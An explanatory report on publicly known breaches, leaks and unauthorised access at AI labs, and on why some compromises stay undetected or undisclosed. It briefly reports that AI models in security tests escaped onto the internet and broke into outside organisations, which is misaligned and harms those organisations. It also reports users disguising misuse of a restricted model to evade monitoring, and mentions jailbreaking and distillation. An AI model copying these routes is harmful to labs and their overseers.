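# Security Breaches at Leading AI Labs, and Whether Some Remain Unknown to the Public

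## What a compromise is, and who may know about it

Leading AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Criminals, competitors and governments have reasons to want what these companies keep private. Some break-ins, leaks and thefts are publicly known, but it is hard to say how many are not. A compromise is unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, people or data, whether or not the intruder takes anything. The public learns of a compromise only if someone notices it and someone then discloses it.

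### What a lab holds that is worth stealing

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are the asset that gets most of the attention. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without its developer. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, singled out weights because they contain the result of nearly everything expensive about making a model: reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that cost but still needs computing power and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND put the cost of computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief might work out the architecture from the weights. RAND also drew up a five-level scale, SL1 to SL5, that rates how capable an attacker a lab can keep from stealing its weights.

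A thief can also run a stolen model without the safeguards that the developer applies to the commercial version, as ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) notes, and the developer cannot cut the thief off. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses mostly on prevention because nobody can "unrelease" weights once they are out.

Stolen weights are worth less for some purposes than people assume. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a thief could make much money selling access to a stolen model, since the victim could release its best model and use its scale to undercut the thief. The thief would also learn little about how the lab does its research beyond the model's architecture. If the lab trained the model on its own internal documents, however, the thief could learn more by questioning it.

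Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model well. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), they include methods for designing and training a model, improving it after training, and running it cheaply. The paper cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one working model immediately, a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Using it requires chips, data and engineers, so a small criminal gang could do little with a stolen method except sell it.

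The two assets also differ in size, which affects whether anyone notices a theft. The weights of a top model run to terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make copying easier to monitor or prevent. An algorithmic secret may fit in a few sentences. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that some secrets worth $100 million are a few lines of code, according to TechRider's *CEO-ul Anthropic susține că spioni din China încearcă să fure „secrete algoritmice”*, a Romanian report of his remarks. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even a transformative idea could escape through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party, which no network monitor would detect.

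Labs also have to protect product plans, code, customer data and the identities of customers, which Brundage lists in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Source code contains many algorithmic secrets in working form, and it can show an intruder how the lab's systems fit together, which helps with the next break-in. Customer data has little to do with building AI, but a blackmailer or an intelligence service could use what people and companies typed into the product.

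Unauthorised access to a model that the public cannot use is also a compromise. Conger reports in *Autonomous Threat* that in April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos, a model built to find security flaws, so that they could fix their defences first. An outsider with a working login could use Mythos to find flaws in somebody else's network.

The models' discoveries are a newer kind of secret. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, but no immediate threat to the public. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI*, they had restricted internal access to the findings and withheld their testing methods. A foreign intelligence service that collects encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later, might want those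 findings more than it wants any model.

### Four events that headlines merge

News reports use "stolen", "leaked" and "hacked" for at least four different events.

The first is access to a model, where someone uses a system without permission but does not take a copy of it. A small group from a private online forum did this with Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release, according to a Bloomberg report that SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The reports describe only use, which Anthropic could end by revoking access. Fortune (2026) nevertheless wrote that the model had "leaked", a word that suggests a copy in circulation.

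Theft of internal information covers documents, messages, code and customer records. It often involves exfiltration, the copying of data out of an organisation without permission, but information can also get out through conversation. The thief may be an insider, an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. The organisation can change its passwords after a theft, but it cannot make a stolen training method secret again.

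Theft of weights means that somebody outside the lab holds a file from which they can run the model indefinitely.

Distillation is better treated as abuse of a product than as a break-in. It means training one model on another model's answers, which copies some of the other model's abilities without taking its weights. Labs routinely do this to their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The access was unauthorised in the limited sense that it broke Anthropic's terms and its ban on commercial use from China. But the account holders saw roughly what a paying customer sees, and every question passed through servers that Anthropic could watch. According to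 a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, distillation is not illegal in itself and cannot reproduce a leading model's full abilities, although US officials have warned Chinese regulators that some of it may amount to intellectual-property theft.

Coverage of a White House memo in April 2026 often blurred this distinction. The memo accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and of jailbreaking models (prompting them to break their rules). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) explained this accurately under a headline about stolen secrets. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) went further, saying that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models. Politicians blur the distinction too.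 A bill before Congress that deals with extraction through queries is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes. Anyone who counts such stories as break-ins will count too many. The confusion can also make a lab look more secure than it is, because it can truthfully say that nobody took its weights even if somebody took its research notes.

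The events are connected. According to Fortune, the outsiders who used Anthropic's Mythos model guessed where to find it partly from information about the company's practices that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup.

### Who may know

An undetected compromise is one that the victim does not know about, and it results from weak monitoring. An undisclosed compromise is one that the victim or a government knows about but has decided not to make public. People often treat both as "secret breaches" despite their different causes.

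| Who knows, apart from the intruder | Undetected? | Undisclosed? | Does the public know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | No | No |
| The victim's security team | No | Yes | No |
| Staff and board | No | Yes | No |
| Authorities, told in confidence | No | Yes | No |
| Readers of a press report based on unnamed sources | Usually not | Yes, until the victim or a government confirms it | In part |
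| Everybody, because the victim announced it | No | No | Yes |

A government may learn from its own spying that someone has infiltrated a company and not tell the company. That compromise is both undetected by the victim and undisclosed by the government.

A case can stay in the top row for months even when the intruder means no harm. During security tests in 2026, Anthropic's model reached the internet by mistake and broke into outside organisations. These were not breaches of a lab, but they illustrate the sequence. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that the intrusions went back as far as April and that nobody discovered them until Anthropic audited its tests in July. Anthropic ran the audit because OpenAI had just disclosed a similar accident. "Anthropic found these hacks because they started looking for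 them," said Gregory Allen, a former US defence official. The announcement moved only part of the case to the bottom row, because the public still did not learn which organisations the model had entered.

The middle rows are hard to illustrate because cases that fit them are not public. The closest example is the encryption findings, though they too concern something other than a breach. OpenAI and Anthropic said they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They did not disclose the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot tell how long the findings stayed confidential. Labs and the government can evidently share sensitive security information without telling the public, but these findings are no evidence that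 they have done so with a break-in.

Press reports from unnamed sources give readers less information than an announcement would. In the Mythos case, Bloomberg had one person familiar with the matter, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration, which together are strong evidence that outsiders were using the model. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and that it had no indication that its own systems were affected. Readers cannot tell from this reply whether the company knew before the reporters called. The weight of "no indication" also depends on how complete a company's logs are, since a company with no monitoring could honestly say the same.

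Announcements by victims are the best evidence, but the victim chooses which cases to disclose, when to disclose them, and which details to include. After OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face, the library of AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face first announced that an autonomous system had got in, and the public learned only days later that it was OpenAI's. Anthropic's post on distillation is unusually detailed, with counts for each accused company, but Anthropic also uses the post to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but a company has more reason to publish a case that makes a rival look bad than one in which its own staff left a server open.

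### From attempt to disclosure

Every publicly known compromise has passed through four stages: attempt, entry, detection and disclosure.

Criminals, state-backed groups (hackers who work for a government or under its direction) and insiders, who already have access, may all attempt a compromise. Outsiders get in with stolen passwords, through a supplier, or sometimes with a zero-day, a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and hasn't fixed. Dwell time is the time between the intruder's first access and the intrusion's discovery. An intrusion that nobody ever discovers has no recorded dwell time, so any average leaves out the best-hidden cases. Public disclosure, if it happens, usually follows discovery, but a journalist, a supplier or a boastful hacker may tell the public before the victim's own security team has noticed anything.

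The last two stages determine how much the public learns. If N compromises happen, victims detect a share d of them, and the public hears of a share s of those detected, then the public hears of N × d × s. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten compromises happen, victims detect half of them, and two in five of those detected are disclosed. The public then hears of two. Of the other eight, five are undetected and three are detected but undisclosed. Better monitoring would reduce the five but not the three, which would become public only if victims had to report them or changed their minds about disclosure.

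Real shares will be uneven. An extortionist has to make contact to get paid, while a spy's success depends on going unnoticed. The known cases are therefore a poor sample of the unknown ones, and probably lean towards attackers who reveal themselves or make mistakes. A lab that improves its monitoring may also announce more compromises than a careless competitor because it finds more.

### What "have the labs been compromised?" asks

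People who ask whether leading AI labs have been compromised usually don't say whether they mean at least one lab or every lab, and the odds differ greatly between the two. The question also includes four smaller questions about what happened.

- Has anybody ever had a foothold, such as a working login, an infected laptop or a recruited employee? This is the lowest bar, and one careless contractor may be enough to clear it.
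- Has anybody stolen secrets? A foothold in the wrong part of the company may yield nothing of value, and a talkative researcher can give away a training method with no break-in at all.
- Has anybody stolen weights? That normally takes access to closely guarded systems and the removal of a very large file, so evidence of a foothold, or even of stolen documents, goes only a little way towards a yes.
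- Does anybody have access now? An old breach that the lab found and closed is a different problem from an intruder who is still reading the mail. The Mythos group still had its access at the time of Bloomberg's report in April 2026, according to Fortune.

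## Recorded break-ins and leaks at AI companies

### OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The public learned of this in July 2024, when the New York Times published an account from two unnamed people familiar with the incident. *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), in The Star, reprints that account in full. The two sources said the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. But the stolen details concerned the design of its technology, so the hacker may well have obtained algorithmic secrets, though no weights.

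Executives told the staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) adds that they also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI. According to the two sources, the executives saw no need for an announcement because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed that the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not think the incident threatened national security.

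Both reasons are weak, though not absurd. Counting only customers' and partners' data leaves out what a rival or foreign government would most want from an AI lab. OpenAI made its own judgement about the hacker without the investigators best placed to trace one, and even a private individual can sell copied material to anyone. OpenAI may have been right about this person, but outsiders cannot check.

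After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical work at OpenAI on preventing serious harm from future AI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. His argument did not depend on the hacker being a spy, since an intelligence service could presumably also read a forum that one person acting alone had accessed. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to it. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) relays a report by The Information that he was fired for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Aschenbrenner had alluded to the breach on a podcast before the Times reported it, but had not given the details.

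OpenAI effectively confirmed the breach in its response to the story. It told reporters that it had shared the matter with its board and employees the year before and had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue", according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*. The response leaves out how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted and who noticed it, as does the Times account.

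### Microsoft's corporate email

Much more is public about a break-in at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer and an AI developer itself, because Microsoft published two notices about it. In the first, on 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) attributed the intrusion to a Russian state-backed group it calls Midnight Blizzard. In late November 2023, the group got into an old test account with a password spray, which tries a few common passwords against many accounts. It then used that account's permissions to read a "very small percentage" of corporate mailboxes, including those of senior leaders and security and legal staff, and copied some emails and attachments. Microsoft's security team detected the intrusion on 12 January, after six or seven weeks, and the company told the public a week later.

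The January notice reported no evidence that the group had reached customers' systems, source code or AI systems. On 8 March Microsoft (2024) revised part of that, reporting that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get further in and had reached some of the company's source code repositories (where programmers store code) and internal systems. The group's password sprays had increased as much as tenfold in February from an already large volume in January. The March notice repeats the assurance about customer-facing systems but does not mention AI systems, so it is unclear whether the January statement about them still held.

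This affects how to read other companies' notices, most of which include some version of "we have found no evidence". A week after detection, that phrase means only that investigators have found none so far. In this case it was out of date within seven weeks, even though the company sells security products and had strong reasons to investigate thoroughly.

The case is weaker evidence of interest in AI. The state-backed intruders spent weeks inside a company with valuable AI secrets, but were apparently after something else. Microsoft found that they first looked for emails about Midnight Blizzard itself, and neither notice describes an attempt to access models or AI research.

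### Breaches that companies announced quickly

In May 2024, Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for hosting AI applications, and reported it within the same week in *Space secrets leak disclosure*, which BTW Media dates to 31 May. The company suspected that intruders had seen some of the "secrets" that users store there, the keys and passwords that let one program log in to another. It cancelled some access tokens, emailed their owners, hired outside investigators and informed the police and data protection authorities. It did not say when the access began. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also entered Modal Labs, a cloud platform.

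In May 2026 two AI developers announced break-ins within a day of each other, both caused by the same tampered software. A criminal group called TeamPCP had planted malware in TanStack, a free collection of code for building user interfaces. The malware collected passwords and keys from the computers of programmers who installed it.

The TanStack attack reached two OpenAI employees' devices. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (13 May 2026), the attackers got into a limited set of internal code repositories that the two employees could open, and took "limited credential material" from them. OpenAI said that no other information or code was affected and that it had found no evidence of harm to user data, production systems or intellectual property. The repositories also held signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app really comes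 from OpenAI. An attacker able to use them might pass off malware as ChatGPT, so OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update their apps by 12 June. OpenAI had begun introducing controls against this kind of attack after an earlier incident, but the two devices did not have them yet.

The French developer Mistral AI had a similar infection on one programmer's device, but the consequences for customers were worse. The malware caused tampered versions of Mistral's software packages to go online for a few hours on the night of 11 to 12 May. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) explains that one set of packages was harmless because it pointed to a file that did not exist, while another collected credentials from any Linux machine that ran it. Mistral published the notice on 12 May and closed its investigation two days later, having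 found "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure".

TeamPCP then offered about 450 Mistral repositories for sale. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* describes five gigabytes of code, allegedly for training, fine-tuning and running models, priced at a negotiable $25,000. The group threatened to release everything for free if nobody bought it within a week. Mistral disclosed more to the security site BleepingComputer than it had in its own notice, saying the attackers had compromised a codebase management system but not its core repositories, research environments or user data. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* found no public evidence that the files were authentic.

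The price gives some reason to doubt the sellers. If Amodei is roughly right that a few lines of code can be worth $100 million, $25,000 is oddly low for a leading European developer's training methods. The files may have been unimportant, or TeamPCP may not have known what it had. Either way, Mistral did not disclose in its notice that anyone had got into a system that manages its code.

When Hugging Face, OpenAI and Mistral published these notices, they needed users to replace keys, update an app or remove a bad package. They could hardly have asked for this without making the problem public. The 2023 forum breach required nothing of OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI did not announce it publicly. These cases are few, and Microsoft fits the pattern poorly, but they suggest that labs are least likely to announce a breach promptly when the stolen material is their own research.

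### The intruders who reported themselves

In 2026 Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity start-up, breached OpenAI while looking for flaws under its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who find and report them. On 23 July its researchers found a fault in Discourse, the third-party software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Mint, describes what followed.

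The flaw was in how the forum processed certain image files. The researchers asked a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to vetted security professionals to write code to exploit it, but the attempt failed. Anthropic released Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the new model had produced a working attack. The researchers used a malicious profile picture to take control of the forum's server, where they found tokens that keep users signed in. Those tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. One employee's ChatGPT account was connected to the company's private code, so the researchers could read files by asking the chatbot for them.

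The researchers had reached a repository named "Monorepo". People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that it holds the company's algorithmic secrets, but that they do not think it contains model weights. The researchers said they stopped once they realised how sensitive the material was. As proof, they left a proposed edit to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and of code changes.

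OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the researchers who carried it out. It fixed the problem within 14 hours of their report and paid them $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts*. The intrusion became public eight weeks later, on 18 September, when the researchers described it on X.

Whether this counts as a compromise is debatable, since OpenAI invites such testing, but it is strong evidence about the company's defences. A small team got from a public forum to OpenAI's algorithmic secrets in about two days. Criminals could have tried the same thing, since the security company ThreatDown found illicit access to similar cyber-capable AI accounts on sale for as little as $800. OpenAI's quoted reply covers the researchers' access and the tokens the company cancelled, but not whether anyone else had used the same route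 first.

OpenAI then looked for other weaknesses. Greg Brockman, its president, said the company took a quarter of its production engineers off their projects to work on defence, and that they "found a number of serious issues" and fixed them. He did not say what the issues were or whether anyone had exploited them.

### Files left in the open

In January 2025 the cloud-security company Wiz examined the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model had just become famous, and within minutes found a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Wiz counted more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. A visitor could also have taken full control of the database and perhaps copied other files from the server. Wiz says it only listed what was there, and that DeepSeek closed the database promptly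 after its warning. Wiz published its post on Wednesday, 29 January (Fortune, 2025).

The oldest log entries dated from 6 January, which suggests the database was public for at most about three weeks, though it may have become public before the log began. Wiz did not say in its post who else may have visited. Wiz found the database within minutes, so others may have found it too and not disclosed it.

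Anthropic had two exposures within a week in March 2026. The first involved the system that stores content for its website. Uploaded files were public unless someone marked them private, and staff had apparently forgotten to do so for some of them. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Many were discarded images and logos, but others described a private retreat for European chief executives and an unreleased model that Anthropic called its most capable yet. According to Fortune (2026), the model was Claude Mythos, which a draft announcement said posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

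Two outside researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. Anthropic secured it after Fortune contacted the company on 26 March, and Fortune published its story that evening. Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system and said that the files were early drafts that did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. It did not say when the files had become public.

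Days later Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its popular programming tool. Companies normally release only the finished version of such a program, but Anthropic had uploaded the original code as well, around 500,000 lines in some 1,900 files. Somebody pointed this out on X, and the news was public by 31 March. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) explains that competitors might care because some of Claude Code's ability comes from its "harness", the software around the model that directs its use of other tools and limits what it may do. The leak exposed the harness but not the model's weights. Paz worried more that the code might reveal details of Anthropic's internal systems that could help a sophisticated attacker later.

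Anthropic called this "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said that no sensitive customer data or credentials were involved. The label is defensible because nobody had entered the company's systems, but the distinction would matter little to a competitor studying the code. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in much the same way in February 2025, so this was the second such mistake with the product in about thirteen months.

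Accidents like these probably take up more of the public record than their importance warrants, because any journalist or hobbyist can come across a file on the open internet.

### Leaked weights

Two well-known leaks made working models publicly available, and in both the leaker seems to have started with a copy the developer had shared.

Meta's LLaMA model leaked in early 2023. Meta had offered it only to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that somebody posted a file-sharing link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and that users there claimed to be running the model on their own machines. Vice described it as the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief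 executive that the full model had appeared online within days and that Meta's vetting seemed minimal (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

The second appeared on 4chan under the name Miqu in January 2024. Users argued over what it was, and some suspected that Mistral had leaked its own model as a stunt, according to VentureBeat. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed in a post that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Meta's Llama 2 (Dataconomy, 2024). The copy was quantised, meaning that its weights had been stored less precisely to make the file smaller, and it carried a watermark that could identify it as Mistral's.

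Although Miqu was an old model, early tests by users found it as good as or better than Mistral's strongest openly released model in most cases, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 beat it, according to The Decoder. Anyone could inspect the weights, but outsiders could not be sure whose they were until Mensch posted that they were Mistral's.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on risks from advanced AI, states that as of December 2025 there were "no confirmed, publicly documented instances of model weight theft". The LLaMA and Miqu leaks do not contradict this if theft means taking weights from someone who never gave you a copy. The same passage evidently distinguishes theft from leaks, since it lists "theft or leakage" as two ways in which closed models can get out. The statement therefore does not rule out leaks like these, in which companies lost control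 of their weights.

The words "confirmed" and "publicly documented" exclude any theft that was undetected, undisclosed, or suspected by investigators who could not confirm it. The statement also covers only weights, not training methods like those the hacker may have copied from OpenAI's forum. The review adds that leading AI companies have had other breaches, and gives the breach of Microsoft's email as its example.

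The statement is evidence against the claim that weight thefts are common and easily noticed. If criminals had been stealing leading models to sell or publish, some case would probably have surfaced by the end of 2025. The statement is much weaker evidence against theft by a spy service that wanted one copy and kept it secret.

News coverage up to early December 2026 still does not appear to include a confirmed theft of a leading lab's model weights. In that year's incidents, the Hacktron researchers gained access to code, TeamPCP advertised code, and Anthropic accidentally published code. The outsiders who used Claude Mythos Preview without permission had access to the model but no copy of it. Fortune counts this incident among several lapses involving that model.

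No outside break-in at Google, Meta or xAI seems to have made the news in 2026. However, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reported in April on a breach at Mercor, a training-data supplier that counts Meta among its customers. Hackers probably find Google, Meta and xAI no less attractive than OpenAI or Mistral. The lack of reported break-ins could reflect better defences, but it could also reflect poor monitoring or a habit of not disclosing them.

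### From event to publication

In several cases the date of first access is unknown, so the gap between access and announcement may be longer than calculated. The announcement dates are much more certain.

| Case | What outsiders could reach | Who told the public, and when | Gap between event and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff forum, early 2023 | Staff discussions of how its technology works | New York Times, July 2024 | More than 14 months after staff heard; longer from entry |
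| Meta's LLaMA, early 2023 | Full weights | An anonymous poster on 4chan | None: the leak was public |
| Microsoft email, from late November 2023 | Emails, later some source code | Microsoft, 19 January 2024; source code on 8 March | Seven or eight weeks from entry, one week from detection |
| Mistral's Miqu, January 2024 | Weights of an older model | A poster on 4chan; Mistral confirmed on 31 January | None for the leak; its origin came out later |
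| Hugging Face Spaces, May 2024 | Probably some users' keys and passwords | Hugging Face, 31 May 2024 | Days from detection; date of entry unknown |
| DeepSeek database, January 2025 | Users' chats, keys, internal logs | Wiz, 29 January 2025 | Perhaps up to three weeks |
| Anthropic website files, March 2026 | Close to 3,000 unpublished files | Fortune, 26 March 2026 | Same day as the company's fix; start unknown |
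| Claude Code, March 2026 | About 500,000 lines of source code | A post on X, by 31 March 2026 | Apparently short |
| Mistral and TanStack, May 2026 | One device, a codebase management system | Mistral, 12 May 2026, with more in a later press report | About a day for the tampered packages |
| OpenAI and TanStack, May 2026 | Two devices, credentials in code repositories | OpenAI, 13 May 2026 | Apparently days |
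| OpenAI's Monorepo, July 2026 | Private code, said to hold algorithmic secrets | Hacktron AI, 18 September 2026 | Eight weeks |

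## Entry through contractors, suppliers and employees

Several of the 2026 break-ins began outside the lab that was breached. Suppliers, contractors and employees already have some access to a lab's models, code or data, and an outsider can use that access instead of attacking the guarded core network where the lab trains and keeps its models.

### How borrowed access works

Labs pay other firms to write training examples, rate models' answers and test models before release. The people who do this work need accounts and sometimes an API key, a string of characters that lets a program send requests to a model. An outsider can get a key by persuading a worker to share it, infecting the worker's computer with malware, or exploiting a flaw in the work platform. The outsider's requests then look to the lab like the vendor's ordinary work. What the outsider can access depends on how the lab has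 set up the key. A key for rating one model's answers should give access only to that model.

Attackers can also get in through software packages. Programmers build on free components that other people maintain, and those components rely on others. An attacker who steals a maintainer's publishing password can upload a new version that contains malware. A programmer at a lab installs the update, often without looking at it, and the malware runs with that programmer's permissions. It collects the passwords and keys on the machine and sends them to the attacker, who can then log in as the programmer. The attacker doesn't have to choose the lab in advance and can check later which companies' systems the stolen keys open. This is how the tampered TanStack code of May 2026 reached two OpenAI employees' devices and some of the company's internal code.

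Employees have the easiest route in because the lab has already given them access. An outsider can recruit an employee or send someone to apply for a job.

On all these routes, the lab's records show a known account doing what it has permission to do, so a firewall has nothing to block. Somebody has to notice that the account is active at an odd hour or is requesting models or files that its owner doesn't need.

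### Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and around 40 other organisations.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described the private forum whose members had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord where members gathered intelligence on unreleased AI models. The member whose credentials they used worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE.

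Besides the credentials, the group needed to know where on Anthropic's systems the model was. The Next Web reports that they guessed its web address from the pattern of Anthropic's addresses for other models. Data stolen from Mercor had helped them learn that pattern. The guess apparently worked because the contractor's login gave access to more than the contractor's assignments required. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* notes that Bloomberg's source said the group could also reach a number of other unreleased Anthropic models, which fits that explanation.

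The group used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says they did this so that Anthropic would not notice them and cut off their access. Requests for simple websites would not stand out in a search for cyberattacks. A spy who wanted to keep such access could do the same.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez for *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026) that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. Lindner inferred this from how easy the entry was and offered no sign of Chinese access. Lindner also blamed the number of people allowed access, which probably included thousands at the partner companies. But the forum member worked for a firm that evaluates models for Anthropic, so a shorter list of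 partners would not have kept that person out.

In August, Anthropic published an account of one incident in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the account. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip in April 2026. Its investigation found that a few workers at data-labelling vendors, firms that label and rate material for training, had used a flaw to get an API key and run models they did not need for their jobs. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day.

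| | Press reports, April | Anthropic's account, August |
|---|---|---|
| Who got in | A handful of forum members, one of them employed by a contractor that evaluates models | A few contractors at data-labelling vendors |
| How | The contractor's credentials and a guess at the model's address | An API key, obtained through a flaw in a data-collection platform |
| Which models | Mythos Preview and other unreleased models | Several models, including Mythos Preview |
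| For how long | From 7 April, and still going when Bloomberg reported on 21 April | Several weeks, about two of them with Mythos Preview |
| How Anthropic learned of it | It was "investigating a report" | An outside tip |
| What stayed out of reach | Anthropic's own systems, as far as it knew | Weights, customer data and the core network |

The two accounts probably describe the same event. Both place it in a vendor's environment in April and involve a contractor and the same restricted model. The durations also match, since 7 April to Bloomberg's report on 21 April is exactly two weeks. Most of the differences are what one would expect when a member of the group and the company's investigators describe the same thing. For example, a forum member might call an API key "credentials" without knowing or caring how a colleague got it.

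Some differences are harder to explain. Coverage of Anthropic's account describes the users as contractors who strayed outside their assigned work, and does not mention a forum whose other members had no business with Anthropic. The Next Web covered both stories and did not connect them. The 90 minutes also do not quite fit Fortune's statement on 23 April that the group still had access, though Fortune was repeating what Bloomberg had written two days earlier. If the accounts describe separate events, Anthropic's position was worse, because two groups got into its most restricted model through contractors in the same month.

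Somebody outside Anthropic found the intrusion, whether the tip was Bloomberg's request for comment or came from someone else before that. Anthropic reacted quickly once it knew, within 90 minutes, but its monitoring had by then missed about two weeks of use of Mythos Preview and, in total, several weeks of misuse of the key. Anthropic had restricted the model because of the harm it could do if misused, so it had good reason to watch who was using it.

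Without the tip, the access could have continued until the key expired or somebody happened to fix the flaw. The people involved were also unusually easy to expose because they belonged to a group, and at least one person who knew about it was willing to give a reporter a live demonstration. A single contractor who found the same flaw and told nobody would have been much harder to catch.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that probably nobody used the access to work on biological weapons, and would worry most about distillation, or training a rival model on Mythos Preview's answers. Anyone attempting this would have had about two weeks to collect answers.

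### Fifty thousand people with a login

The same report describes a weakness in Anthropic's use of contractors that matters more than one stolen key. About 50,000 people worked on its human feedback platforms, where workers converse with models and judge their answers. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors", which Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) describes as malicious people with little skill. The report concedes in a footnote that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. The Next Web adds that applying to test models for dangerous behaviour would have been enough.

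An intruder who gets hired doesn't need to steal a password, and this is hard to prevent in a large workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 50,000 would take such a job in order to misuse it, and that these people apply independently. The chance that a workforce of 50,000 includes at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^50,000, or about 63 per cent. If the share is one in 10,000, the chance is above 99 per cent. Most of these workers could reach very little, and one bad hire on a feedback platform is far less serious than a stolen model, but the Mythos case started with contractors of this kind.

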